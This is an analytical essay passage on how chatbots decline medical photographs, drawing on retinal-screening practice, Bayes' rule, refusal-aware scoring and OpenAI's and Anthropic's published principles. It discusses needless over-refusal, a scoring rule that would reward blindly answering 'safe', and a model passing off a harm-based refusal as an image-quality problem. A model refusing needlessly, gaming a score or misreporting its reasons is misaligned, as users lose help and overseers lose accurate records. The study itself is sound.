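Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the two cases differ. Suppose again that 1% of the moles are melanomas, and that a warning sign would be visible in dim photographs of 30% of melanomas and 5% of harmless moles. Then

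P(melanoma | sign) = 0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 5.7%

P(melanoma | no sign) = 0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.74%

A visible sign raises the probability of melanoma nearly sixfold. Seeing no sign lowers it only from 1% to 0.74%, because most signs would not show in the photograph even if they were present.

Users who know that the chatbot usually mentions warning signs may still assume, when a reply mentions none, that it checked for them and found nothing. The chatbot therefore has to explain that the photograph would not have shown most of them.

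The rule also depends on knowing which mistake is worse. That is clear for moles and wild mushrooms. But if someone sends a half-legible job offer and asks whether to accept it, it isn't obvious whether wrongly encouraging them or wrongly discouraging them would be worse.

### Published refusal rates

Like the makers of retinal software, a chatbot developer could publish rejection figures for medical photographs. These would give the share of photographs the chatbot declined at first, the share still without an answer at the end of the conversation, and the reasons.

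OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, has sections on vision, health and hallucinations. It also has a section on "safe completions", OpenAI's term for responses that stay helpful near a safety limit, and a separate one for users under 18. This separates results by user group, but for refusals based on safety rather than inadequate input.

For the mole photographs, breakdowns by skin tone would be more useful. A lighting check that measured only brightness could reject more photographs of dark skin, even when the mole was clearly visible. Developers seldom know a user's skin tone and have good reasons not to record it. They could instead recruit volunteers with a range of skin tones and photograph their moles with the same phones under the same lamps. A large AI company could afford a bigger sample than most screening trials have had.

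Publishing a refusal rate could also tempt developers to lower it by letting the model guess, so they would need to publish the error rate on answered questions next to it. A risk-coverage curve shows both.

### Scores that count refusals

Applied to the mole without adjustment, the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward reassurance. At their 90% threshold, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9. If 1% of moles are melanomas, a model that called every mole safe without looking at the photograph would average

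0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points

This is far more than the zero it would get for declining. The penalty for a false "safe" would have to exceed 99 points before blindly answering "safe" scored worse than declining. The formula applies the same penalty to every mistake, even though a missed melanoma is much worse than a needless trip to the doctor.

Worst-case counting would not help either, since a model trained on it would have every reason to guess.

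A better method is to label unreadable photographs as unanswerable in advance and give a model no credit for any verdict on them, as Kirichenko and colleagues do with incomplete questions. The paired test in *Dr. No* could keep models from declining readable photographs as well. Each mole would appear in one well-lit photograph and one dim one, and a model would get credit only if it assessed the first correctly and declined the second. Someone would have to label the photographs as readable or unreadable, though, and experts disagree about borderline quality.

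| Feature | Already proposed or built | Extrapolated from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check | DermAssist and TrueImage, for skin photographs | Choosing the check to suit the user's question |
| Useful reason | DermAssist and TrueImage | Testing the reason by swapping in a better photograph |
| Limited retries | IDx-DR | A limit on verdicts in a chatbot |
| Named recipient | OpenAI and Anthropic, for emergencies | A recipient for ordinary declined questions |
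| Warning without reassurance | England's rule for graders | The same rule for a chatbot |
| Published rates | Retinal trials | Chatbot refusals by reason and skin tone |
| Scoring refusals | Kalai and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues, *Dr. No* | A larger penalty for a false "safe", and paired photographs |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about declining

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now has five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Anthropic's constitution addresses many of the same topics. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

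| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The model should be truthful about what it is uncertain about | Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has |
| Unclear requests | The model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask or offer a safer alternative where needed | Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Declining | Since September 2025, safe completion has replaced the earlier refusal style | Claude should be open about declining, but need not always give its reasons |

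Both documents seem to support telling the user that the dim photograph is too dark to judge and that they should take another or see a doctor. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of OpenAI's defaults is that the model should approach questions objectively and not take a particular perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. This default is especially relevant because someone who asks whether a mole is safe usually hopes the answer is yes.

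The documents differ more on explaining refusals. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, while Anthropic lets Claude decline without giving its reasons. Withholding reasons makes sense when an explanation would help someone get around a safety rule, but a model has no such need when a photograph is too dark to grade.

Neither company's general principles are as specific as England's written standard for retinal photographs. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An example of a mole photographed in slightly poor light would teach a model more than a completely black photograph, which is an obvious case.

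These are also statements of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet.

### Where the comparison fails

IDx-DR performs one task using four photographs, so its designers could decide in advance what those photographs had to show. Most requests to a chatbot have no such standard. Someone who asks for a speech for their sister's wedding has left out nearly everything about her, but few people would want to answer twenty questions before seeing a draft. It is often better to write a draft, state its assumptions, and let the user correct them. The user will notice a wrong guess about the sister's hobbies and can fix it in a minute, but can't tell when a guess about whether a mole is dangerous is wrong.

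The consequences of a needless refusal are also harder to predict for a chatbot than for a screening clinic, where the patient usually needs another photograph or another appointment. A chatbot user who is refused might see a doctor, ask a less careful chatbot or give up. In terms of Chow's rule, the cost of rejection varies with the question and the user, so no single confidence threshold can be right for all of them.

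In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A refusal to discuss moles might serve that goal without helping the user.

Clinical rejection offers the least guidance on refusals meant to prevent harm. Suppose the user now asks how to cut the mole off at home. A better photograph wouldn't help the model decide whether to answer, because people who agreed on every medical fact could still disagree about whether to give an adult those instructions. Mowshowitz reads the new Spec as leaning towards warning people and then letting them decide. That is a position on how much to respect a person's choices, which no quality check could confirm or refute.

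A model can also present one kind of refusal as the other. A chatbot that doesn't discuss home surgery might say instead that the photograph of the mole is too unclear. The user would retake the photograph for nothing, and anyone counting refusals would wrongly record this one as an image-quality problem.

### Whether models should decline more often or less

Kirichenko and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues want models to decline more often. In its constitution, Anthropic puts more weight on the opposite danger, excessive caution, which it treats as having real downsides. It asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and find the best response to all of them. OpenAI has also tried to reduce needless caution, changing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Retinal screening also has sceptics of rejection,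 such as Sulman and colleagues, who graded poor images rather than risk excluding the sickest patients.

Much of this disagreement is about different questions, since those who want more abstention are mostly thinking of missing evidence, while those who complain about caution are mostly thinking of requests that a model could have answered well. Making a model more cautious in general would be a poor response to either concern, because it might stop the chatbot from judging the dim photograph but could also stop it from discussing a sharp one.

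Critics of abstention have a point about the dim photograph if the chatbot says only "I can't tell", since in the invented example that reply sent the fewest people with melanoma to a doctor. Their case is much weaker if the chatbot also asks for a better picture, because a user whose next photograph is sharp has lost about a minute.
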